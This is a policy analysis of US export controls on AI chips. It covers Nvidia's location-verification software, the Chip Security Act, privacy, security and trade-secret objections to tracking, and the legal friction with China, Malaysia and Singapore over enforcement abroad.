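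On November 30, 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to appear in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no start date for the requirement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by then and that its records feed into BIS audits. Nvidia also said that it would continue to visit customers after delivery.

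This was a considerable change for a company that had opposed tighter controls. But smugglers sent an estimated total of more than 450,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the number that the tool covered. The requirement also applies only to cloud companies that Nvidia can identify, which are probably less likely to smuggle chips than buyers it can't identify.

BIS would also be relying on Nvidia, which profits from the sales it is checking. Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delays, so BIS would need the raw measurements, or landmark servers of its own, to confirm the results independently. Whether Fleet Intelligence would meet CSET's criteria probably depends on which of its data BIS uses, since a signed reply with a measured delay is fairly strong evidence and a list of chips on the operator's screen is much weaker.

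Some honest customers may welcome the tool. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks. Rudometkin said the company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped those customers get approved.

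### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "untested" and "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives contradicted this in private, responding "yeah, of course we can do this" when the discussion turned to technical safeguards. Foster told MIT Technology Review about this in November and acknowledged that Nvidia had never put it in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

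Foster's account alone is weak evidence, because he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has confirmed the conversation, but other evidence supports it. Technical experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed with him in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100.

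Google's parent company, Alphabet, may have been doing something similar for some time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft. Alphabet's task is easier, however, because it controls the buildings and the people running them have no reason to hide the chips.

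Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in May 2025 that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale", partly because chips sit deep inside complicated and often opaque systems. As a claim about engineering, this is much less convincing now that Nvidia's software monitors more than 100,000 chips. The industry association's word "untested" is easier to defend, because Fleet Intelligence began with customers who chose to install it and so has produced little public evidence of how well location checks work when the owner is trying to deceive the checker.

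The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". A system that flags some chips as suspicious could be useful long before it can prove where every chip is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* makes this case, arguing that location checks would help BIS focus its few investigators on suspicious activity. Huang did not dispute that the technology could help when he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), said Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

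Foster wants to go further than tracking. According to Newsroom America, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before each chip could connect. That would be much more intrusive than measuring a delay, because a mistake could stop a lawful data centre from working.

### Chips in transit, offline chips and remote users

A chip that has not been installed cannot reply to a ping, so this method could not have located the 600,000 or so H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 while they remained there. Smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them, so the first sign of trouble may be a data centre that never comes online. If its owner says that construction is running late, months could pass before anyone becomes suspicious.

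Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the old method of tracking shipments, in which company employees watched a production run and then accompanied the sealed crates to their destination. This is expensive and open to abuse, and nobody could do it for millions of chips. Shipping records and the trackers that US authorities hide in some shipments partly make up for this.

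Other chips are offline on purpose, because some organisations keep sensitive computers "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks. A ping requirement would force these organisations to open a connection. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits for these data centres instead. This is reasonable, but BIS would have to limit the exception, because otherwise any owner who did not want to reply to pings could claim to be air-gapped.

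A location check cannot identify remote users either. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors examine how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate this as moderately effective, but it would require more access than a ping because auditors would have to see customer records.

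## Privacy, trade secrets and security: objections to collecting the data

Customer records reveal much more about a data centre's business than a ping reveals about a chip. Objections to "monitoring" often concern only one of these kinds of data, so it helps to sort the data by how much they would reveal to an outsider.

| What the data reveal | What an outsider could do with them | US rules and proposals that call for them |
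|---|---|---|
| A chip's country or region | Very little | Chip Security Act, if BIS chose pings |
| The chip's site | Find a building to rob, spy on or attack | 2024 programme for trusted data centres; H200 rule; audits under the Chip Security Act |
| How many chips a company has, and their general use | Estimate its capacity and guess its plans | 2024 programme; BIS's 2024 proposal for AI reporting, never finalised |
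| Who the company's customers are | Poach them, or learn who is training a model | 2024 programme; H200 rule's list of remote users; November 2026 rule, which depends on who the customer is |
| What the chips are computing | Copy a model or read private data | None |

BIS's 2024 proposal, with its questions about training plans and safety tests, came closest to the last row. Trusted data centres also have to describe what customers use their computing power for, but a description reveals far less than the computation itself.

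Data from one row can reveal facts in another. A ping that identifies each chip also lets someone count the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply does not prove diversion. For the same reason, the share of chips replying each hour would roughly show how busy the company was.

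Suppose a rival learned that a company had 20,000 H200s. If they ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform

20,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 6.8 × 10^23 operations a day.

At that rate, training a model with 10^26 operations would take almost five months, so the rival would know roughly how soon to expect such a model.

Some critics of location checks prefer alternatives that reveal more about chip users. Tech Policy Press wants Congress to focus on who acquires chips and how they use them, and CSIS wants cloud companies to verify and monitor high-risk AI workloads. These measures could catch remote users, whom location checks miss, but anyone who opposes location checks on privacy grounds has more reason to worry about these alternatives.

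### When data-protection law applies

Most of this information is about companies, so it falls outside data-protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person. Neither the serial number of a chip in a company's data centre nor the number of chips there is normally personal data.

Monitoring can still collect some personal data, such as the name of the employee who signs a statement, video of staff during an inspection, the identity of an individual shareholder, and the account of a freelance developer who rents a server. If auditors examine usage logs, they may also see login names and internet addresses.

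The GDPR applies when a company processes personal data in connection with an office or other establishment in the EU, even if the servers are elsewhere. It can also apply to a company outside the EU that offers services to people inside it. The Malaysian data centre in the earlier example could come under the GDPR if it marketed its servers to individual developers in Paris.

An American order does not by itself justify handing over personal data under the GDPR, because the "legal obligation" that can justify processing must come from EU or member state law. Article 48 allows courts and authorities to enforce a foreign demand for personal data only if the demand is based on an international agreement, although a company may have other legal grounds for the transfer. Often the simplest solution would be to remove individuals' names and send the rest.

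The EU's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, also protects some information about companies. It requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data stored in the EU where that would conflict with EU or national law. A provider could cite this rule to resist a request for a customer's trade secrets.

### Whether a tracking function makes chips less secure

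The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, argues that a tracking function could make every chip that has it easier to attack. Exported chips are the same models that American and allied governments, armed forces and infrastructure operators use. If all of them had the function, an attacker who found one flaw could use it to locate sensitive systems or disrupt the chips. Old chips could stay vulnerable for years, and security teams already struggle to protect equipment that manufacturers no longer support.

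The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that modern AI chips can already prove their identity and configuration to an outsider. Cloud companies use this feature to check that nobody has tampered with a customer's work. A software update could extend it to location, using channels the chip's owner already controls. The check would run separately from the customer's computations.

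This is a good answer for the chip itself. In a ping check, the chip receives a random number and returns a signature, which gives an attacker little to exploit. More of the risk is in the surrounding software. CSIS notes that advanced chips have no network connection of their own, so a program on the server has to relay the messages, and a flaw in that program could let an attacker into the server. Data centres that already use remote monitoring accept a similar risk, but for an air-gapped one the risk would be new.

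Someone could steal the collected data without attacking any chips. They would learn little about where a military computer was from a list of pings accurate to 50 miles (80 km), the accuracy that the Action Fund gives, but a registry of street addresses would be much more useful to them. The 50-mile figure also does not guarantee privacy, because more servers and better connections would make the location check more precise.

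If the owner controls the software, as claimed, that should reassure an honest data centre, but it would also let a smuggler switch the software off. BIS could treat chips that are not reporting as suspicious, but many of them would have innocent explanations.

The Action Fund describes software that a careful company could write, but its security will depend on how companies actually build it. CSIS recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body, review the methods before Congress requires them. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for consultation with privacy and cybersecurity experts before the first rule. But it does not expressly require an analysis of whether the mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities until an assessment due two years after enactment,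 when the first mechanisms could already have been compulsory for a year. The instruction to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks also applies only to later improvements. It would make more sense to analyze and reduce these risks before the first mechanisms become compulsory.

### What the Clipper chip shows

Opponents of chip tracking often compare it to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while giving the government a way to decrypt them. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, has cited the Clipper chip as a cautionary tale.

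The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds that the Clipper chip required new hardware and exposed private conversations, while a ping needs only software and exposes no content. These differences make the Clipper chip a poor guide to the privacy risk of pings.

In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip with a government backdoor. Users could forge the data that gave the government access, and so keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrongly writes that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The equivalent problem for AI chips would be a smuggler who faked a reply to a tracking request, rather than a hacker who broke into a data centre. The Clipper chip may therefore be a better guide to whether tracking would work than to whether it would make data centres less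 secure.

### From a location check to remote disabling

Some opponents fear that requiring chips to report their location will lead to disabling chips found where they aren't permitted. Once the government can require tracking software and knows which chips fail the location check, disabling those chips is an obvious next proposal.

As evidence, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points to the 2025 Senate version of the bill, which would have had officials study ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips. It also cites a 2024 proposal for "offline licensing" from RAND, a research organisation. Each licence would let a chip do a limited amount of processing, and the user would have to keep renewing it. Refusing to renew the licence would stop the chip without a shutdown command. RAND also suggested restricting which other chips a chip could communicate with, which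 could prevent someone from building a large cluster.

Nvidia said in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It listed CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use its chips. The June amendment would leave out much of this equipment because it excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres. But hospitals also rely on data centres, so a mistaken shutdown could still endanger patients.

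Supporters have a legal answer and a technical one, which is that the ping software could not slow a chip down or turn it off, so the chip would keep working even in Shenzhen. This is true of the function they describe. But a chip's manufacturer also supplies its firmware and drivers, so it could in principle already release an update that stopped the chip from working. A location check adds little to this power. A rule that made owners install every update, or made chips stop working without a recent one, would be more worrying.

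The legal answer is weaker. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it relies on does not forbid them; it only stops short of requiring them. Congress could make the answer much stronger by writing that Commerce "may not" require a kill switch. A later Congress could repeal that ban, but officials could not use their existing powers to get around it.

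Such a ban might also reassure customers who distrust the government more than the manufacturer. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but argues that a government mandate would make it look as if American control over AI technology were growing. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushing to require unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. Foreign governments have also raised objections, about American authority as well as the design of the chips.

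### Whether trade secrets would stay secret

A cloud company may accept that a location check is safe and still not want BIS to have its customer list. It may fear that someone will leak its information or that officials will use it for another purpose. Rivals could use the list to approach its customers, and its capacity figures could weaken its position in price negotiations. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, so a foreign cloud company has some reason to worry that its information would help American competitors.

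Supporters reply that the data would stay with companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says that companies, not the government, would prove that chips were in authorised places. The Fund's longer defence of the bill adds that agencies would get no real-time feed and that companies would report to them only credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

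That describes when companies would have had to report under the 2025 bill, but not what the government could collect itself. CSIS notes that the 2025 bill already gave Commerce authority to monitor how exported chips were used and to collect data from exporters. Under the June 2026 amendment, BIS could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. Commerce could choose not to create this record, or limit it to chips that failed a check. Until Commerce writes the rule, nobody can promise that the data will stay with companies.

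Nvidia would often be the company holding the data, which may not reassure its customers. Nvidia has invested in some of the cloud companies that buy its chips, including CoreWeave, so CoreWeave's competitors might not want Nvidia to know how busy their servers are.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that operators already collect far more sensitive information than location, such as each chip's temperature and power consumption. Power consumption can reveal when a company is training a model. This is a fair reply to the objection that a ping is an unprecedented intrusion. But an operator that collects these data for its own use can keep them private, and a customer that chooses a supplier's monitoring tool can negotiate over who sees the results. The customer has no such choice when the government requires the report. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory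 for foreign neoclouds reduces that choice even without a new law.

### Who may see what BIS collects

ECRA's main protection for this information is section 1761(h), codified at *§ 4820. Enforcement*. It covers information BIS gets through licence applications, required reports and records, investigations and its other work under the law. BIS must withhold this information from the public, even if someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The June amendment would apply the same protection to data BIS collects under the Chip Security Act.

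Several parts of the government can still see the information:

- A congressional committee with responsibility for the subject can get it if its chair or senior minority member asks. Neither the committee nor a member may disclose confidential submissions unless the full committee determines that withholding them is contrary to the national interest.
- The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, can also get it. Its staff may disclose confidential submissions only to Congress.
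- Officials must pass information relevant to enforcement to other agencies that enforce export controls, subject to the protection of intelligence and investigations.
- Agencies with no enforcement role can receive licensing or enforcement information case by case.

The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, a legal opinion on ECRA's predecessor, concluded that a similar provision barred disclosure to the public but not to other agencies. Under that reading, Commerce could give the information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies without first deciding that this served the national interest. Other agencies may therefore also read a customer list that a company sends to BIS.

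The congressional exception also matters, as companies learned in November 2026 when the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the chip licensing records. Section 1761(h) sets no specific penalty for a member of Congress who publishes confidential files without the full committee's determination, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over their legislative acts. Executive branch employees face a more concrete threat of punishment, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

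The larger gap is that Section 1761(h) restricts who can see the information but does not limit its use to export controls. Commerce could consult a chip registry while planning a tariff or preparing for trade talks, for example, without making anything public. The section also sets no deadline for BIS to delete the data, and the five-year rule for companies' records does not cover BIS's copies.

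Commerce could fill both gaps in its rule by allowing officials to use location data only to investigate diversion and improve export controls, and by deleting the timings of successful pings after a year. Records of failed checks and changes of ownership would be worth keeping longer, because they could help trace a chip found in China years later. Any limit should still allow statistical use of the data, since officials would otherwise lose much of the evidence they need to revise the rules.

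These protections do not cover data that only the company holds. If Nvidia collects a customer's location data and BIS never asks for them, contracts and ordinary privacy or trade-secret law apply instead.

### Designs that reveal less

Much of the data need not reach BIS. The designs below would let BIS check compliance while seeing less data, though each would make some kinds of diversion harder to investigate.

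| Design | What BIS would normally see | What BIS would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer | Whether each chip is confirmed outside China and other restricted countries | Signs of unexpected moves between permitted countries |
| Third-party holder | Failed checks and overall totals | Direct access to the full records |
| Anonymous replies | How many of a data centre's chips replied | Which chips are missing |
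| Sealed customer list | A code that fixes the list's contents | The names, unless it asks for them |

In the yes-or-no design, a server would time the chip's reply as usual but would not pass on the distance. If a chip in Johor replied to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, BIS would receive only "confirmed". A slower reply would produce "not confirmed" and require follow-up. This rule would keep the check coarse even if the servers became more precise. BIS could check the answers against a random sample of the original timings. A yes-or-no answer would be enough for the June amendment, which covers only diversion to destinations of concern.

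An independent organisation could run the servers and hold the registry, so that neither Nvidia nor BIS had the full record. It would tell BIS about chips that failed a check, and release more only if BIS showed a reason to suspect a particular company. These limits would need a legal basis, because BIS could otherwise subpoena an American organisation for the full record. The security risk would remain, because an organisation holding all the data would be an attractive target for hackers.

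Anonymous replies would need a different kind of signature, because the ones Nvidia's chips now use identify each chip. With a technique called direct anonymous attestation, a chip can prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. Each chip can also attach a tag that stays the same for a month and then changes, so that no chip is counted twice in that month. If a data centre had registered 2,000 chips and produced only 1,700 different tags, BIS would know that 300 were missing but not which ones. The owner would then have to identify the chips individually. The security chips in many ordinary computers support this technique, but using it for AI chips would require at least new firmware, and someone would have to test whether it was fast enough for a ping.

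Customer lists need another approach, because a ping contains no information about customers. A data centre operator could add a long random number to its list and run both through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. It would send BIS only the code, from which BIS could not work out the names. If BIS later investigated, the operator would hand over the list and the random number, and BIS would check that they produced the same code. Changing even one name would produce a different code, so the operator could not rewrite the list without detection after learning of the investigation. It could, however, have left a customer off from the start.

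## Sovereignty: China, Malaysia, Singapore and the reach of US rules

A sealed customer list would keep a Malaysian data centre's customer information from BIS, but an American rule would still require the data centre to keep the list. China rejects such rules when they interfere with its companies' trade in other countries. Singapore and Malaysia are willing to help stop diversion, but mostly through their own laws. What BIS can learn about a chip in Asia therefore depends partly on what these governments allow.

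### Writing a rule and enforcing it abroad

States generally accept that a government may regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do anywhere. Many also accept that it may regulate conduct abroad that threatens its security or has serious effects at home, though they disagree about how far this power extends. The United States can therefore tell Nvidia, an American company, what to do in any country. A rule for a Singapore distributor that sells a Taiwan-made server to a Malaysian data centre is harder to justify, and the United States has to base it on national security or on the American technology behind the chip.

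American allies have disputed the technology argument before. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its export controls to European companies that were supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, including some that only used American technology under licence. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver its equipment despite the American ban, and the United States withdrew the measures that November. The foreign-direct-product rule for chips relies on much the same reasoning but has survived better, probably because chip factories depend far more on American tools than the pipeline's suppliers did.

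Even if a government may write a rule for conduct abroad, it may not enforce that rule on another country's territory without that country's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in 1927, in a case between France and Turkey about a collision at sea. From Washington, BIS can fine a Malaysian company or refuse it future chips, but it cannot send agents to search the company's building in Johor unless Malaysia agrees.

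An end-use check needs permission because the officer is doing government work in another country. The company has to let the officer in, the host government has to accept that the officer is working there, and neither can consent for the other. Governments differ in how formally they treat a foreign official who only asks questions and looks at servers with the owner's agreement.

It is less clear whether a ping needs the host country's consent. If Nvidia runs the check under a contract with its customer, two companies are agreeing to exchange data. If BIS ran its own landmark server in Singapore and sent messages to chips in Malaysia, both governments could reasonably expect BIS to ask first, and no settled international rule covers this. Leaving the pings to companies would avoid the problem, but BIS would then depend on measurements made by the seller.

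### How BIS gets permission to inspect

For China, BIS relies on the 2004 End-Use Visit Understanding. BIS asks the Chinese Ministry of Commerce for a visit, and the ministry arranges it and sends its own officials along. The ministry can delay a visit it dislikes without refusing it, and the goods can be moved in the meantime.

In October 2022 BIS gave host governments 60 days to allow a check after it requested one. If a government missed that deadline, BIS would start adding the company to the Unverified List, which makes the company harder to supply. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List. That December, BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List because it had completed their checks with the ministry's help. At the same time, it moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because it still could not check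 them.

The policy punishes a company for its government's delay, which is hard on a company that would willingly admit inspectors. But it seems to have worked on China, whose government still wanted American goods for its companies. It would probably work less well for the H200, now that Beijing has kept most of the licensed chips out of the mainland and Nvidia has stopped shipping more.

In a more cooperative case, BIS visited Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company it suspected of diverting chips, on June 24, 2025. The check was voluntary, and it was how Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore's police and customs had opened their own investigation in February. American investigators had started in 2024 and had asked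 Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The two friendly governments had been investigating the same company for more than four months, and at least one of them did not know about the other's investigation.

### China's inquiry into the H20

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or let someone disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator did not publish technical evidence that the H20 had one.

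No law required tracking at the time. The Chip Security Act was only a two-month-old bill, but the proposal alone gave Chinese officials an argument against American chips. The summons came only weeks after the Trump administration reversed its restriction on the H20. Officials may have been worried about security, or they may have wanted a reason to steer companies towards Chinese chips, or quite possibly both.

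The worry about location had some basis, since new software can add a ping check to chips already in use. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence five months after the summons. Customers install the program knowingly, so it is not a backdoor and does not contradict Nvidia's denial. But a regulator who wants to discourage purchases can now cite a real product and Nvidia's decision to require it for many cloud companies abroad.

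### Chinese laws against helping foreign regulators

China's Data Security Law of 2021 might prevent a Chinese company from answering BIS, even if it wanted to. Under the law, anyone in China needs official approval before giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. If BIS subpoenaed a cloud company in Beijing for its usage logs, the company would have to ask the Chinese government first. It is less clear whether the law covers the customer list that a buyer supplies under the H200 rule, because the buyer gives the list to the exporter as part of a sale.

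China added two decrees in April 2026. One of these, Decree 834, covers collecting information about supply chains inside China. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) warns that ordinary questionnaires and on-site inspections could now attract scrutiny as a national security matter. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes the decree more narrowly, as allowing action against people who collect such information in violation of Chinese law. Under either reading, a private auditor counting H200s in Shenzhen would take a greater risk than a BIS officer whose visit the Ministry of Commerce had arranged, which is a drawback of private audits.

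Decree 835 is aimed at foreign governments that try to regulate conduct outside their borders. It covers foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or its companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains how it works:

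1. Officials decide whether a foreign measure is improper, partly by asking whether the conduct has an "appropriate nexus" with the country that wants to regulate it.
2. Once they have identified a measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so.
3. The government can put foreign companies that promote or take part in the measure on a Malicious Entity List, freeze their assets in China and restrict their trade with it.
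4. A Chinese company that loses out can sue whoever carried out the measure.

China first used the decree against the European Union. The European Commission was investigating whether subsidies had given Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, an unfair advantage, and it reportedly demanded extensive information from Chinese banks. On May 15, 2026, two Chinese ministries prohibited anyone in China from assisting. Morrison Foerster notes that the case involved no sanctions and no known final decision against Nuctech, so China intervened while a foreign regulator was still gathering evidence. BIS would also be gathering evidence if it asked a company in China who was behind a cloud account in Malaysia.

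In early 2026, Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled energy company, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million that the banks had frozen or handed over under American sanctions. Haiyue was not under sanctions, and the cases were still pending when Morrison Foerster described them. A Chinese AI company might similarly sue a cloud provider that cut it off because of the November 2026 rule, at least if the provider had a subsidiary or assets in China.

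EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) explains that the rule applies to data centres "anywhere in the world". China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures. This wording is close to the test in China's 2021 Blocking Rules, which deal with foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with third countries, and may hint that a blocking order is possible. China issued its first order under those rules in May 2026,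 against American sanctions on five oil refineries.

A Malaysian data centre could then be caught between the two governments. If it rented out too many chips to a Chinese company without a licence, BIS could cut off its supply. If it refused to rent them, China could put it on the Malicious Entity List. China objects to the reach of American rules, but it would be pressuring the data centre in much the same way, by threatening its access to a market.

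So far, China has been selective. Chinese companies, or the exporters acting for them, gave BIS enough information to win approval for hundreds of thousands of chips, and the Chinese government's restrictions on those purchases concerned imports. Morrison Foerster expects Chinese regulators to concentrate on major disputes and sensitive sectors, including AI. The sensible course for BIS is to get the information it needs before delivery, because afterwards a Chinese company that is reluctant to provide it can also cite Chinese law as a reason to refuse.

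### Malaysia's permit requirement

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked the country to monitor every incoming shipment of Nvidia chips. That July, his ministry announced controls on chips leaving the country. Anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would need a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 and must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead.

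This avoids most of the legal difficulty. Malaysia has full authority over its ports, its customs officers can open a crate without foreign permission, and its courts can punish a company that ignores a summons from Washington. Before the chips leave, the ministry also learns who is sending them and where they are supposed to be going.

But a chip needs a permit only when it moves. If the server in Johor stays there and serves customers in China, the permit system produces no record. BIS also does not automatically receive the permit files, and smugglers do not apply for permits or licences.

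Malaysia's own records may also be incomplete. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that on November 13, 2026, sixteen months after the permit announcement, the ministry was checking with customs whether anyone had reexported chips brought into Malaysia, and whether they had done so lawfully. If the permit files had been a full record of departures, this should have been a quick search, though some chips may have left before permits were required.

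### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore's government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie to get around them. A buyer who tells a server manufacturer that the servers are for a company in Malaysia, knowing that they are for someone else, may have committed fraud under Singapore law. The court need not decide whether the American rule that prompted the lie applies in Singapore. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included this kind of fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

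Under this approach, a prosecutor has to prove that the statement was false, and the proof is usually in another country. In the Megaspeed case, the servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and the police needed records from both ends of the journey. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that the server maker Super Micro gave limited cooperation and that American authorities, whom Singapore first asked for help in July 2025, had provided little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked the evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. Investigations into the company and six other people continue, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

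BIS has trouble getting records from Singapore, and Singapore has had the same trouble with the United States. The United States may have had a good reason, since its prosecutors were building their own case against a co-founder of Super Micro and may not have wanted to share evidence. Still, a government will find it harder to get foreign records if it does not share its own.

Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's worldwide revenue but only 1 percent of the chips are in use there, according to figures for 2025 in Tham (2026), *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the chips counted as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Inspecting every data centre in Singapore would therefore reveal little about most of the chips its companies buy, and inspectors would learn much more from the invoices and end-user declarations in those companies' offices.

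When the United States announced the November 2026 rule, which singled out Singapore and four other countries as diversion risks, Singapore did not object in principle. Its ministers said they were studying the rule and asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, a phrase that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, used (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks. A week later he went further and said the two governments were trying to work out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

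The mechanism could become a standing agreement to let BIS inspect, so that BIS would not have to negotiate each visit. The Prime Minister also called it a complex undertaking, because Singapore does not have full information about where the chips end up. It is also unclear whether BIS could see company records or only visit buildings. Given the gap between 22 percent and 1 percent, access to records matters more than access to buildings.

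### Whether tracking drives buyers to Chinese chips

CSIS argues that the more closely people associate American chips with enforcement, the easier it becomes for foreign suppliers to present theirs as neutral. It expects China to use even limited tracking as an argument for self-reliance. As evidence, it cites the Clipper encryption chip of the 1990s and the F-35 fighter jet. It says Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35, partly because of concerns about American control through software. These comparisons are of limited use because buyers of encryption and fighter jets had several alternatives, while few suppliers could replace a large order from Nvidia.

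The sales figures may be less persuasive than they first appear. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from about $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, just as Washington began to require a licence, to about $50 million in the quarter that ended that October. By then, Washington had allowed sales again and the Chinese regulator had raised concerns about backdoors. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

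Fear of tracking does not explain all of this. China's government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, and it later held up the H200 too. Many of the companies seem less concerned about tracking. Exporters asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, even though buyers had to disclose their intended remote users, and the exporters presumably expected to find customers for them. The evidence from China suggests that a government may use tracking as a reason to block purchases, but it is much weaker evidence that customers would refuse to buy if they were free to choose.

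There is less evidence from outside China. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei's Ascend chips, but the government distanced itself from the announcement within days. BIS had just warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because they were probably made with American technology without permission. American rules may therefore still apply to a Malaysian company that buys from Huawei to escape them. This makes switching to Huawei less likely, though it also supports the complaint that the rules reach too far.

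Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives a different reason for customers to leave. It argues that American chip policy has been so erratic that allies and middle powers should be wary of depending on AI systems they do not control, and it describes the growth of national AI projects as a response to this. If that is the main problem, dropping the tracking requirement would not bring these customers back. A stable rule with tracking might reassure them more than a lenient one that could change next year.

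Supporters of verification reply that it would increase sales, because officials could approve exports they would otherwise consider too risky. CSIS criticises compulsory tracking but favours a voluntary version in which trusted companies would prove where their chips are in return for easier access. The November rule has a similar arrangement, exempting American buyers whose sellers report the purchases. In November 2025 the Commerce Department also approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, or the equivalent, for each of two state-backed Gulf companies, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

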